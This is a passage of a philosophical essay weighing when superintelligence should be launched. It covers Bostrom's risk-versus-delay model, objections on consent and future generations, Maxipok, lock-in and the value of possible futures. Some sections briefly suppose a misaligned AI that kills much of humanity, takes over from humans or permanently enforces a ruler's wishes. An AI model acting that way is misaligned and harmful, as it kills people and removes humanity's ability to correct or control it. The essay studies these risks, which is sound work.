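| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Launch after 4 months | Launch after 9.4 years | Launch after 12.7 years |
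|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 701 years | 452 years | 348 years |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 718 years | 910 years | 896 years |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 720 years | 983 years | 996 years |

No launch date suits all three people. If everyone waits for the date that is best for the youngest, the person with 10 years left loses half their life expectancy, mainly because they have only a 28 percent chance of living until then. An early launch takes 276 years off the youngest person's life expectancy, because the risk is still 48 percent at that point. Serious illness, like old age, favors an earlier launch. A patient with one year to live should want an immediate launch at any risk below 90 percent.

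The conflict is probably sharper than the table shows. The formula spreads each person's risk of death evenly over the years, but a healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade and so could wait even longer.

The model doesn't imply postponing the launch forever, because the risk would keep falling towards 19 percent in the meantime. One reader in the forum discussion had suspected that it did, since each year's population would again have about 40 years left. Bostrom does see a way for people to keep postponing, however. If those in charge are never very old or very sick, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with the same preference may have replaced them.

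The risk worth accepting also depends on income, because someone with a hard life has less to lose and more to gain. If success brought only 20 extra years, a person whose life became no better should accept a risk of up to 33 percent, while someone whose life became ten times as good should accept up to 93 percent. If success brought 1,400 years, their limits would be 97.1 and 99.7 percent. Rich and poor people therefore disagree most if superintelligence brings great wealth but little extra life.

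According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left to wait, on average, than people in rich countries. Poor countries' younger populations narrow this gap but don't close it, since life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years.

#### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The old, the sick and the poor generally do better with an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier.

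The old may not be worse off, though, because they have already had more life. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, when there is only one dose of the treatment. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less. He also considers the view that about 70 years is a full life and that more years add little. This view would push the launch much later, since the young would have the most to lose and the old would already have had a full life.

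Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the pain and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so most of them evidently still wanted more life after 70, even in hospital.

The argument from priority also requires the worst off to receive the treatments. One reader in the forum discussion suggests that perhaps only the world's 3,000 billionaires would get them, in which case average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. If one person in ten received them, the average after a success would be 176 years, and a 77 percent risk would still pass the simple test. Yet nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom leaves most questions about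 who benefits outside his paper, though for the poor they may matter more than when superintelligence arrives.

### People who don't exist yet

The model gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent. One critic in the forum discussion calls this indifference sociopathic and points out that the same reasoning could have justified any earlier generation in gambling humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The same arithmetic would have favored people in 1700 taking a potion with a 50 percent chance of making them immortal and a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

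Bostrom doesn't treat the person-affecting view as a complete ethics. He defends studying it partly because governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they were neutral between all possible people. He notes that they spend far more on comforts for the living than on storing nuclear waste. This describes governments fairly, but it doesn't show that they are right. Many of the paper's sentences also leave out the assumption that future people don't count. For example, Bostrom calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only under that assumption.

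Even a modest concern for later generations makes the preferred delay much longer. The reader who reprogrammed the model for the forum discussion supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. But about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch, compared with about 2 percent under the 8-month delay. A 10 percent sacrifice sounds small partly because it averages those deaths with the survivors' much longer lives.

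### What living people want for posterity

People alive now also care about future people. They may want their great-grandchildren to exist or human history to continue, and an ethics that counts only existing people should still count those wishes.

Bostrom thinks affection between people now alive roughly cancels out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he may accept an earlier one for hers. Häggström objects that this leaves out people's concern for generations not yet born, a concern he shares. Unborn people have no opposing wish for an earlier launch, so nothing cancels that concern. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. That is hard to accept, because a living person's wish about the future is still personal.

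It is uncertain how strong the wish is. In the forum discussion, one side points to falling birth rates and slow action on climate change as signs that most people care much more about those now alive than about future generations. The other side replies that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive still lived out a happy life.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested something close to this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using experiments with 2,507 people from the British and American public and British universities. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third thought extinction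 was uniquely bad, meaning much worse than the deaths alone would make it. Different groups read different versions.

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | About 23% |
| It kills zebras instead | About 44% |
| It makes people sterile but kills nobody | About 47% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term effects | About 50% |
| It kills people, and if humanity survives, the future will be extremely good | About 77% |

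Most people apparently think first of the immediate deaths, which supports the claim that they care mainly about those now alive. But the last version is the closest to Bostrom's gamble, because he assumes that success would lead to a wonderful future. In that version, a large majority thought losing that future was the greater part of the disaster. The experiments don't show how many years of their own lives people would give up to prevent it, and without that number nobody can tell whether the delay should be 8 months or 11 years.

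### Outcomes worse than death

The simple test has only two outcomes, a long life and immediate death. Suppose there is also a probability *s* that people survive for 1,400 years in misery, with each year as bad as a good year is good. Launching then improves people's prospects only if

(1 − *x* − *s*) × 1,400 − *s* × 1,400 > 40.

If *s* is 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97 to 77 percent. If each year of misery is ten times as bad as a good year is good, the second term becomes *s* × 14,000. People should then refuse to launch whenever *s* is above about 9 percent, even with no risk of death.

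One reader in the forum discussion defends the omission by saying that Bostrom deliberately leaves out exotic possibilities. Another answers that fates worse than death happen every day, and that medicine that could keep people healthy for centuries could also keep a prisoner alive that long. The second reader seems right, because the paper's argument relies on such medicine, and so its abuse is hardly too exotic to consider.

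The test also leaves out outcomes that are better than death. If a misaligned superintelligence killed half of humanity, as Greenblatt expects on average, and the other half lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 700 years. Launching would then give a higher life expectancy than the 40 years expected without it, even if misalignment were certain. Bostrom also raises this possibility. The conclusion depends on how the AI would treat the survivors, which is much harder to estimate than how many there would be.

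### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine extended people's lives without superintelligence, it would make sense for them to wait longer for safer AI. Suppose the average person had 100 more years to live instead of 40. If the risk fell by 10 percent a year, people should then launch once it reached about 8 percent, rather than 19 percent. The best delay would rise from 8 months to 8.6 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, and from 9.4 to 17.3 years for a starting risk of 50 percent.

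Bostrom accepts that lower mortality would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years. In another version of his model, ordinary mortality falls to one death per 1,400 people a year once AGI exists. This lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years when AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50 percent. With a lower discount rate and a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause is 22 years.

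A critic in the forum discussion objects that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replies that work on ageing has been slow and that expensive treatments would be hard to provide worldwide. In the paper, he also expects clinical trials to delay the benefits of AI that falls just short of AGI. The same AI could raise mortality by helping people make biological weapons or start wars. In his model, doubling mortality modestly shortens the best pause.

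Bostrom is more open to cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that current methods already preserve people well enough, though hardly anyone uses them. If he is right, a death before the launch might not be final, and waiting would do less harm than the formula assumes. Any cheap treatment that slowed ageing would also make waiting less harmful, so even someone who accepts Bostrom's whole argument has a strong reason to invest in such treatments before gambling on superintelligence.

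### Nobody asked

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in the forum discussion that Bostrom's model lets a social planner decide when to operate without regard to the patient's wishes, though a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. Bostrom answers that a patient can use such a calculation to make the decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are far from ideal, and asks how people might influence them.

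Häggström thinks that isn't enough. He doubts that most people value their lives as the model assumes. If someone asked them what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than name 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. A defender of the model could say that people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström replies that acting on this belief would be paternalism, and that he can't accept paternalism that offers a longer life at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. He therefore demands informed consent from a solid majority of humanity. This argument doesn't depend on the odds, because people may be entitled to refuse the gamble even if it is good for them.

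Polls suggest that consent would be hard to get at present. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of these, 64 percent thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. In Britain, Time's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025) reported a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, in which 60 percent favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans.

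Both sponsors want restrictions, and the two countries hold only about 5 percent of the world's people. The American question also grouped people who would accept superintelligence once it is safe with people who would never accept it. The polls are good evidence that few people want developers to rush, but they don't show how people would answer if offered Bostrom's gamble with a stated risk of death and a stated gain in years, or what level of risk the public would consent to.

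A real vote would raise its own problems. People would need to know the odds to give informed consent, and experts disagree about them. Children couldn't vote, although they would generally gain the most from waiting. The winning side would also decide for the losing side. If 70 percent of humanity approved a launch, 2.4 billion people would face a gamble they had refused. If 70 percent refused, some terminally ill people who would have accepted almost any odds would lose their best chance of survival. Most people think killing someone is worse than letting them die of an illness, which is a reason to require a vote before a launch but not before a delay. Someone who rejects that distinction would also have to ask the dying to consent to a delay.

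## Weighing the gamble for future generations

If future generations count, even a vote of everyone alive today would exclude nearly everyone with a stake in the outcome. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how much those generations would lose from a delay and from a catastrophe.

### Ten million years of delay

A star's energy goes to waste until someone uses it. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. With lifespans of about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars would prevent more than 10 trillion lives. If people used the energy to run human minds on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

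These figures seem to call for the greatest possible speed. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable. Starting ten million years late loses 1 percent of that future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. If the chance of success is *p* and a delay of *D* years raises it by one percentage point, the delay is worthwhile when

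(*p* + 0.01) × (1 billion − *D*) > *p* × 1 billion.

*D* can be as high as 10 million years at a success rate of 99 percent, and about 12 million years at 80 percent.

The trade-off between safety and delay is very different for people now alive. In Bostrom's 2026 model, with a 20 percent risk, removing one percentage point of risk adds 14 years to life expectancy, while a year's delay subtracts about 27 years because some people die before the launch. A percentage point of safety is therefore worth about six months of delay. The two calculations differ by a factor of more than 20 million, even though they use the same odds.

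Häggström writes that the 2026 paper came as "a bit of a shock" to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But *Astronomical Waste* already contains the paper's reasoning. If nobody now alive could hope to benefit from space colonization, Bostrom wrote, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. He thought there was at least a 1 percent chance that new medicine would keep some of them alive long enough to benefit. They would then have much more to lose from both extinction and delay, so they would have to balance safety against speed. By contrast, someone who counted all possible people equally should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

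The ten-million-year figure depends on giving distant years full weight. Someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year loses 3 percent of its value by waiting one year, and so would accept only about five months of delay to gain a percentage point of safety. Bostrom notes that his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but the rate has to be tiny. At a discount rate of one part in a million per year, the same percentage point would justify a delay of about 12,000 years.

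The argument also assumes that an AI takeover would destroy nearly all future value. Utilitarians don't favor humans over other beings, so they would have to count the happiness of the AIs that replaced humans, if those AIs could be happy. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the usual argument for delay on utilitarian grounds. How much this weakens the case for delay depends on how good the AIs' future would be. If it were worth a quarter as much as humanity's on average, preventing a takeover would save three-quarters of the value, and the acceptable delay would still be millions of years.

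#### How long anyone should actually wait

Someone who accepts this exchange rate doesn't have to wait ten million years, because further waiting gains little once safety work has removed nearly all the risk. The exchange rate also leaves out the danger that a war or an engineered plague could end humanity in the meantime. Damon Binder weighs such dangers against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

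The table applies this idea to a case from the last section, in which AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would end the other dangers. In the last three rows, the usable future again lasts a billion years.

| Whose interests count | Yearly risk of extinction from other causes | AI risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
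| People now alive | Left out | 19% | 8 months |
| All generations | 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years |
| All generations | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| All generations | None | About 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

Counting future generations therefore lengthens the wait from months to decades, or at most to a century or two. The waits would be longer if safety work advanced more slowly.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that it is rational for selfish actors to accept greater risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make humanity safer. If a new technique cut the starting risk from 40 to 20 percent, people who counted only their own lives would launch after 8 months instead of about 7 years, and the risk at launch would be 19 percent either way.

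### Maxipok

Bostrom turned his argument into a rule of thumb called Maxipok. Under this rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In 2003 he had told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

His arithmetic compares safety with speed. It doesn't compare safety with efforts to improve the future that survivors will have. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi base their case against Maxipok on this gap in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They divide the expected benefit of an action *x* into two parts:

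ΔEV = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The symbols mean:

- ΔEV: the change in expected value compared with a baseline action *b*, such as wasting the time or money
- *P*ₓ and *P*_b: the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe after each action
- *K*ₓ and *K*_b: the expected value of the future after each action, if no such catastrophe happens

The first term is the action's existential impact, the benefit of making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the benefit of making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. Under Maxipok, people should consider only the first term.

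MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and give the authorities permanently greater control over citizens, which would lower the value of civilisation at all later times by 5 percent. If a future without the government is worth 1, its expected value is

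0.99 × 1 = 0.99,

and with the government it is

1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the government does more harm than good. Maxipok recommends it anyway.

The example works only if the danger passes. If terrorists posed a 1 percent risk of extinction in every century, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be about 94 percent, and the government would be the better choice. The formula also gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero, so it can't distinguish painless extinction from permanent mass suffering, although replacing one with the other could matter enormously.

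Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. One bad recommendation about an imaginary government doesn't settle that. MacAskill and Assadi do test a stricter claim than Bostrom made. In their version, when the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk.

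### Futures with nothing in between

Maxipok would be good advice if trajectory impact were always small. It would be under an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which is that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one worth almost nothing and the other close to some very high value, and that no action can produce a future outside them.

Suppose the futures in the upper cluster are worth between 99 and 100, and those in the lower cluster between 0 and 1. Moving a future from the bottom of the upper cluster to the top adds 1 point, while moving it from the lower cluster to the upper one adds at least 98. Nearly all the good anyone can do then comes from preventing catastrophe. Under these assumptions, the world government couldn't lower the value of a good future by 5 percent, because that future would then fall outside the upper cluster.

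Bostrom accepted in 2013 that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously from bad to good. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to think futures don't vary this way.

#### Good societies converge

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. Just as an object that comes close enough to a planet falls towards it, perhaps a society good enough to reach 1 percent of the possible value will go on to reach 90 percent.

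The immortal dictator discussed earlier is a counterexample, since he might never come to care about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that competition would push every society into the same form, because a dictator would have no competitors and future people might understand competitive pressures well enough to resist them together.

A better argument for convergence is based on what people do when they become extremely rich. Suppose a woman values her own consumption logarithmically and gets one millionth of a unit of value from each dollar she spends on doing good. An extra dollar spent on herself adds one unit divided by her consumption, which falls to one millionth when she consumes $1 million. She therefore spends her first $1 million on herself and gives away the rest, which is nothing if she has $500,000 and 99.9 percent of her money if she has $1 billion. In a rich enough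 future, even weakly altruistic people would spend most of their wealth on what they believe to be good.

They could still believe the wrong things. MacAskill and Assadi imagine people who build endless temples to their favourite god. Selfish wishes can also be unlimited. Someone might want to collect as many star systems as possible, or rivals might each want to be the richest.

A defender could reply that people who want to do whatever is truly right, rather than serve a particular cause, have a reason to share evidence and listen to one another, so their beliefs might converge over thousands of years. But this doesn't apply to people who are devoted to their temples and don't want their minds changed. They could commit their resources irrevocably before hearing the other side.

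#### Value has a ceiling

There may be a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilisations may get close to it. Many people think the "common-sense utopia" described earlier, with a hundred billion happy people, seems close to ideal, although it would leave most of the universe unused.

MacAskill has some sympathy for this idea. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, he considered a choice between a similar, guaranteed utopia and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a utopia 20 times as large. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble has twice the expected value of the guaranteed utopia, but he finds it hard to accept that anyone should take it.

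However, the ceiling has to be at just the right height. One formula that MacAskill and Assadi mention uses the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off as it approaches 1. Suppose the present world has 4 percent of the utopia's total wellbeing. If the utopia has 3 units of wellbeing, its value is tanh(3) = 0.995 and the present world's is tanh(0.12) = 0.12, which fits Dichotomy well. If the utopia has 30 units, the present world is already worth 0.83, so the future can add little. If the utopia has only 0.3 units, it is worth 0.29, and larger futures could be much better.

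A ceiling also makes the value of new happy people depend on how many already exist elsewhere. The existence of distant aliens could then change what humans should do, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd. And if the universe is already full of happy aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so two happy galaxies would again be worth nearly twice as much as one.

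Their strongest objection concerns suffering. In one thought experiment, the whole solar system is about to become a place of torture. Someone could use a machine that would either end civilisation painlessly or make the torture ten times as extensive. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the machine makes sense only if the chance of making things worse is below 10 percent. A limit on badness would justify using it at much worse odds, which seems wrong. So there may be a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be.

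In that case some bad futures would be far worse than others, and making a bad future less bad could be the best thing anyone could do. Extinction might even be better than survival. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as any future can be, filling all those systems with torture would be about 10²² times as bad as the best future is good, and even a one in 10²² chance of that outcome would cancel the value of survival.

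One could answer that few beings would go on living in misery if they could end their lives. This makes some of the worst futures less likely, but a torturer could prevent suicide, and nobody can confidently put the probability of such a future below one in 10²². A defender could also insist on a floor after all and accept its consequences. In the same discussion, MacAskill called the views with diminishing value "really problematic" too and said he had no positive view that excited him.

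#### The best uses of resources are vastly better

MacAskill and Assadi use the name "valorium" for a hypothetical use of energy and matter that produces thousands of times as much value as ordinary good uses. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computation that creates the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is possible, a civilisation would have to fill the stars with it or achieve almost nothing by comparison.

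Some people report experiences that were far better than the rest of their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up all the rest of life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic seizures could be worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

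Evidence from the senses suggests a less extreme pattern, because a light's perceived brightness grows roughly with the logarithm of its physical intensity. MacAskill and Assadi also propose a thought experiment in which someone chooses between ten years all as good as the best moments of their life and a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 percent chance of ten neutral years. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than those moments, the gamble would be worth more in expectation, yet most people would probably choose the guaranteed years.

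That choice is weak evidence, because nobody has had the best possible experience. Evolution may also have left humans capable of far less joy than other minds could feel. An animal can lose its life in a minute but can't gain anything as important in that time, so selection pressure was stronger for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure.

MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about valorium, but they reject one argument for it. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't make it likely that people will choose a worthless one, just as General Motors manages to make cars even though almost every possible arrangement of metal is not a car.

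### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that produce it hold 30 percent of the stars and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30 percent of the best possible one. The share could be anything from zero to 100 percent, and the future's value would vary with it.

Increasing the valorium producers' share of the stars could be more useful than reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and the producers will have 30 percent of the stars if it does. If the best future is worth 100, the expected value is 27. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.3, while raising the producers' share by one percentage point adds 0.9.

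A defender of Dichotomy can reply that with enough groups the differences average out. If each of 10,000 equal groups independently had a 30 percent chance of producing valorium, the share that produced it would almost always be between 29 and 31 percent. All surviving futures would then have nearly the same value, and only survival would matter. But the groups probably wouldn't be independent. Most might learn their values from the same few AI systems, or settle space under the same treaty. Anyone who influenced those systems or that treaty could then change the average.

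Uncertainty about whether futures form two clusters, as Dichotomy claims, also weakens Maxipok. If Dichotomy is true, the world government gains 0.01 by preventing extinction and loses almost nothing. If it's false, the net loss is 0.04. If the stakes are the same in both cases, the government is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 80 percent confident in Dichotomy.

The stakes may not be the same, though. If valorium makes the best futures ten times as valuable, its supporters can multiply the gain of 0.01 by ten, which lowers the required confidence to 29 percent. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Someone who gives extra weight to a theory in which the best uses are a thousand times better than ordinary ones should also consider theories in which they are 100,000 or 10 billion times better. Unless each theory is much less likely than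 the one before, the most extreme theory determines the result. There is also no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories, so nobody can be confident that multiplying by ten is legitimate.

### Lock-in

Maxipok could be right even without Dichotomy if only an existential catastrophe had lasting effects. Extinction is permanent, whereas empires have fallen and religions have changed. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised this worry in the discussion that Tremlett hosted. He thought the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions would probably fade with time unless some event made them permanent.

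MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument, even if it succeeds, supports a different rule. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, people should maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives in some form. They would have little reason to work on AI alignment, because a misaligned AI that killed every human would still leave behind a civilisation that humans had started. Anyone who regards such a takeover as a permanent loss already accepts that other events can have lasting effects too.

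They also expect some arrangements to become effectively permanent, which they call lock-in. They think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction and describe two ways lock-in could happen.

The first is through AI that enforces a constitution or a ruler's wishes. Human officials die and their successors have different ideas, but an AI system can make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and compare its current goals with the original ones. The second is through settling space. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and find their targets, while defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If defence is much easier, whoever first settles a star system might keep it indefinitely.

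Earlier events could also have permanent effects by influencing one of these. A dictator who could at first secure only ten years in power might use that time to secure another twenty, and then obtain AGI before those ran out.

MacAskill thought in 2025 that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. The comparison depends on how the two terms are defined. MacAskill defined extinction as the permanent loss of all intelligent life that began on Earth, and gave it a probability of perhaps 1 to 5 percent. Under that definition, an AI takeover that killed all humans but left the AIs in control would count as lock-in rather than extinction.

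A locked-in system would have to last a very long time to support the case against the world government. If the future lasts a billion years, a 5 percent loss outweighs a 1 percent risk of extinction only if the loss lasts more than 200 million years. A regime with a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each century would last 100,000 years on average, which is far too short. Copying an AI's instructions exactly might not be enough either. If its constitution protected "persons", the AI would have to decide whether each new kind of digital mind counted as one, and its rulings could change as it learned more. Control over star systems seems more likely to last that long, because it wouldn't depend on interpreting a text.

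Cotton-Barratt suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures might leave less than 10 percent of the value otherwise possible. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. If he is right, an imaginary world government that reduces the future's value by exactly 5 percent is a poor guide to the choices people will face. Nobody has good evidence about how much value a typical lock-in would destroy.

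### Survival and the rest of the future

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* proposes that people concerned with the long term work on "grand challenges", which are events where today's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Preventing extinction would still qualify, as would deciding what rights digital minds have or who may claim other star systems. Governments could postpone some of these decisions by temporarily banning settlement beyond Earth, or by writing treaties that expire unless renewed.

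Comparing Paretotopia only with catastrophe can hide large differences in value between Paretotopias. Two Paretotopias could be equally good for everyone now alive but lead to very different long-term futures. In one, the first AI companies divide the galaxies among themselves, and the long-term future is worth 30 out of a possible 100. In the other, humanity keeps that decision open until it understands the question better, and the future is worth 90. If the chance of survival is 90 percent in both cases, moving from the first to the second adds 54 points of expected value. Eliminating the 10 percent risk of extinction from the first adds 3 points, and so does raising its value from 30 to just over 33 while leaving the risk unchanged.

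If Dichotomy is true, this example is impossible, and a Paretotopia that avoids existential catastrophe is already close to the best available future. If Dichotomy is false, the difference between two futures that living people would welcome equally can matter as much as the difference between survival and extinction, and someone who compares only "utopia" and "doom" would miss it.

Rival powers such as the United States and China may still find it easier to agree not to destroy the world than to agree on whose values should shape it afterwards. Tyler John, a philosopher in the discussion that Tremlett hosted, described attempts to improve the long-term future, in deliberately cynical terms, as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values. A government that suspected its rival of such a power grab would have a new reason to race, which could raise the risk of the catastrophe that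 both wanted to avoid.

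## Whether a future most people accept is good enough

Rival governments may find it easiest to agree on a future that nearly everyone wants, but nearly everyone can be wrong about what is good. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that most people since the invention of farming have lived with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often even the victims didn't think these practices wrong. If the citizens of ancient Athens had described a world they would all strongly prefer to their own, it might have included more slaves.

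A Paretotopia depends on what people prefer today, so it could preserve whatever they are wrong about. People with very different moral views think the present world falls disastrously short. Some point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, others to more than 70 million abortions a year, and others to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the animals' suffering may outweigh most or all of humanity's gains in wellbeing. If any of these critics is right, a majority of people can live comfortably while an enormous wrong continues.

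### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill examine the common-sense utopia, a future that seems to have very little wrong with it. A hundred billion happy people live there in freedom and peace, on Earth or beyond, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people alive today would probably strongly prefer this future to the present, so it would be a Paretotopia if there were a way to reach it.

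Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how good a future is by giving extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is near-best. A guaranteed future is worth exactly 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Few people would give up a hundred billion happy lives for that coin toss, so common-sense utopia seems to be worth well over 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this intuition appealing but conclude that it is probably wrong.

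#### Mistakes that nobody would notice

The description of common-sense utopia leaves open whether people own the digital minds that work for them. If they do, the minds might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they didn't suffer, and owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed the work. Giving digital minds full rights could also be a mistake. They could multiply quickly, outvote humans and take over most of society, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way.

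The size of the population poses a similar problem. Suppose people run a digital mind for one pleasant afternoon and then delete it, and its life contains 2 units of wellbeing. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a trillion such lives make the world 2 trillion units better. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. If the threshold is 10, each of these lives subtracts 8 units, so a trillion of them make the world 8 trillion units worse.

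People could also misunderstand what wellbeing is. If only pleasure matters, a society full of friendship, art and discovery might waste resources that could have supported far more pleasure. But if friendship, art and discovery matter for their own sake, a universe of blissful machines might be nearly worthless.

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, several times the estimate in the essay on disempowerment. Anyone who values galaxies in proportion to their number would therefore think that a future limited to the Milky Way, even a perfect one, achieves almost none of the possible value. Dividing the galaxies would also be difficult. If people can claim whatever they reach first, a few may take nearly everything. If everyone gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many galaxies will go to people with no use for them. Some environmentalists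 would consider settling any other galaxy a catastrophe.

The inhabitants might never feel that anything was missing. People who were never created can't complain, and inhabitants who can redesign their own preferences could make themselves content with almost anything. Asking people whether they like their future therefore can't reveal this kind of failure.

### One bad factor among many

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their average. They compare this to a person with good friends, a good job and severe depression, whose life may be much closer to an average one than to the best. In one of their examples, a future scores between 0 and 1 on each of six factors and does badly on only one:

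0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 = 0.021.

The scores average 0.78, but their product is about 0.02, so the future has about 2 percent of the possible value. Raising the third score from 0.03 to 0.90 would bring the product to 0.64.

They also consider a model in which a future's score is the product of five factors, each an independent random value between 0 and 1. The average score is then 0.03, and only one future in a thousand scores above 0.48. If 0.48 is the best that people can realistically hope for, fewer than 2 percent of futures are even half as good.

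The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and space. If all five factors always had the same value, about 13 percent of futures would be at least half as good as the best. Multiplying the factors is also an assumption, and it is least convincing for factors that can partly replace one another. The model explains how one overlooked mistake could ruin an otherwise wonderful future, but it can't show how likely that is.

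### How much to risk for something better

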